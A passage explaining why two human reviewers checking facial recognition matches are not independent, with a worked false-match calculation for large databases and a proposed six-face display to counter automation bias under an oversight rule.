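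Two people who check a match proposed by a facial recognition system are unlikely to be independent, even if they never speak. The system has searched the whole database for the face most like the one on camera, so when it is wrong, it tends to propose somebody who looks very similar, which is the kind of error people find hardest to see. A blurred image or an unusual camera angle would also mislead both reviewers in the same way.

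Large databases make this worse. Let *f* be the chance that the system wrongly matches two different people, and *N* the number of faces in the database. If the person on camera isn't in the database, the chance of at least one false match is about

1 − *e*<sup>−*fN*</sup>.

If *f* is one in a million, a search of 10,000 faces produces a false match about 1% of the time, and a search of a million faces produces one 63% of the time. The closest match among a million strangers will also usually look more like the person than the closest match among 10,000.

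Suppose one reviewer would wrongly confirm 20% of false matches. This figure is invented, but an organisation could measure its own by planting false matches. Out of 1,000 false matches, 200 would get past one reviewer and 40 would get past two independent reviewers. With high dependence, in the sense used for the nurses' double checks, the second reviewer would confirm 60% of the false matches that the first had confirmed, so 120 would get past both. The second reviewer would still be useful, but the number of people wrongly identified would be three times what the rule's wording might lead one to expect.

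The Act also requires the system's design to help its overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Awareness may not be enough when the screen shows one name and a similarity score of 98%. The software could instead show each reviewer the camera image beside six faces, in a different order for each reviewer, without showing the score or which face the system chose. Reviewers must also be able to answer "None of these". If the other five faces also resemble the person in the camera image, a reviewer who picks the system's candidate has actually compared the faces. If the two reviewers disagree, the organisation has a reason to stop.

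Both people are still relying on the same photographs. For a serious decision, one of them could check something else, such as a document, a fingerprint or where the person was at the time. Comparing two similar faces can't show that one of them belongs to somebody who was at work in another city that day.
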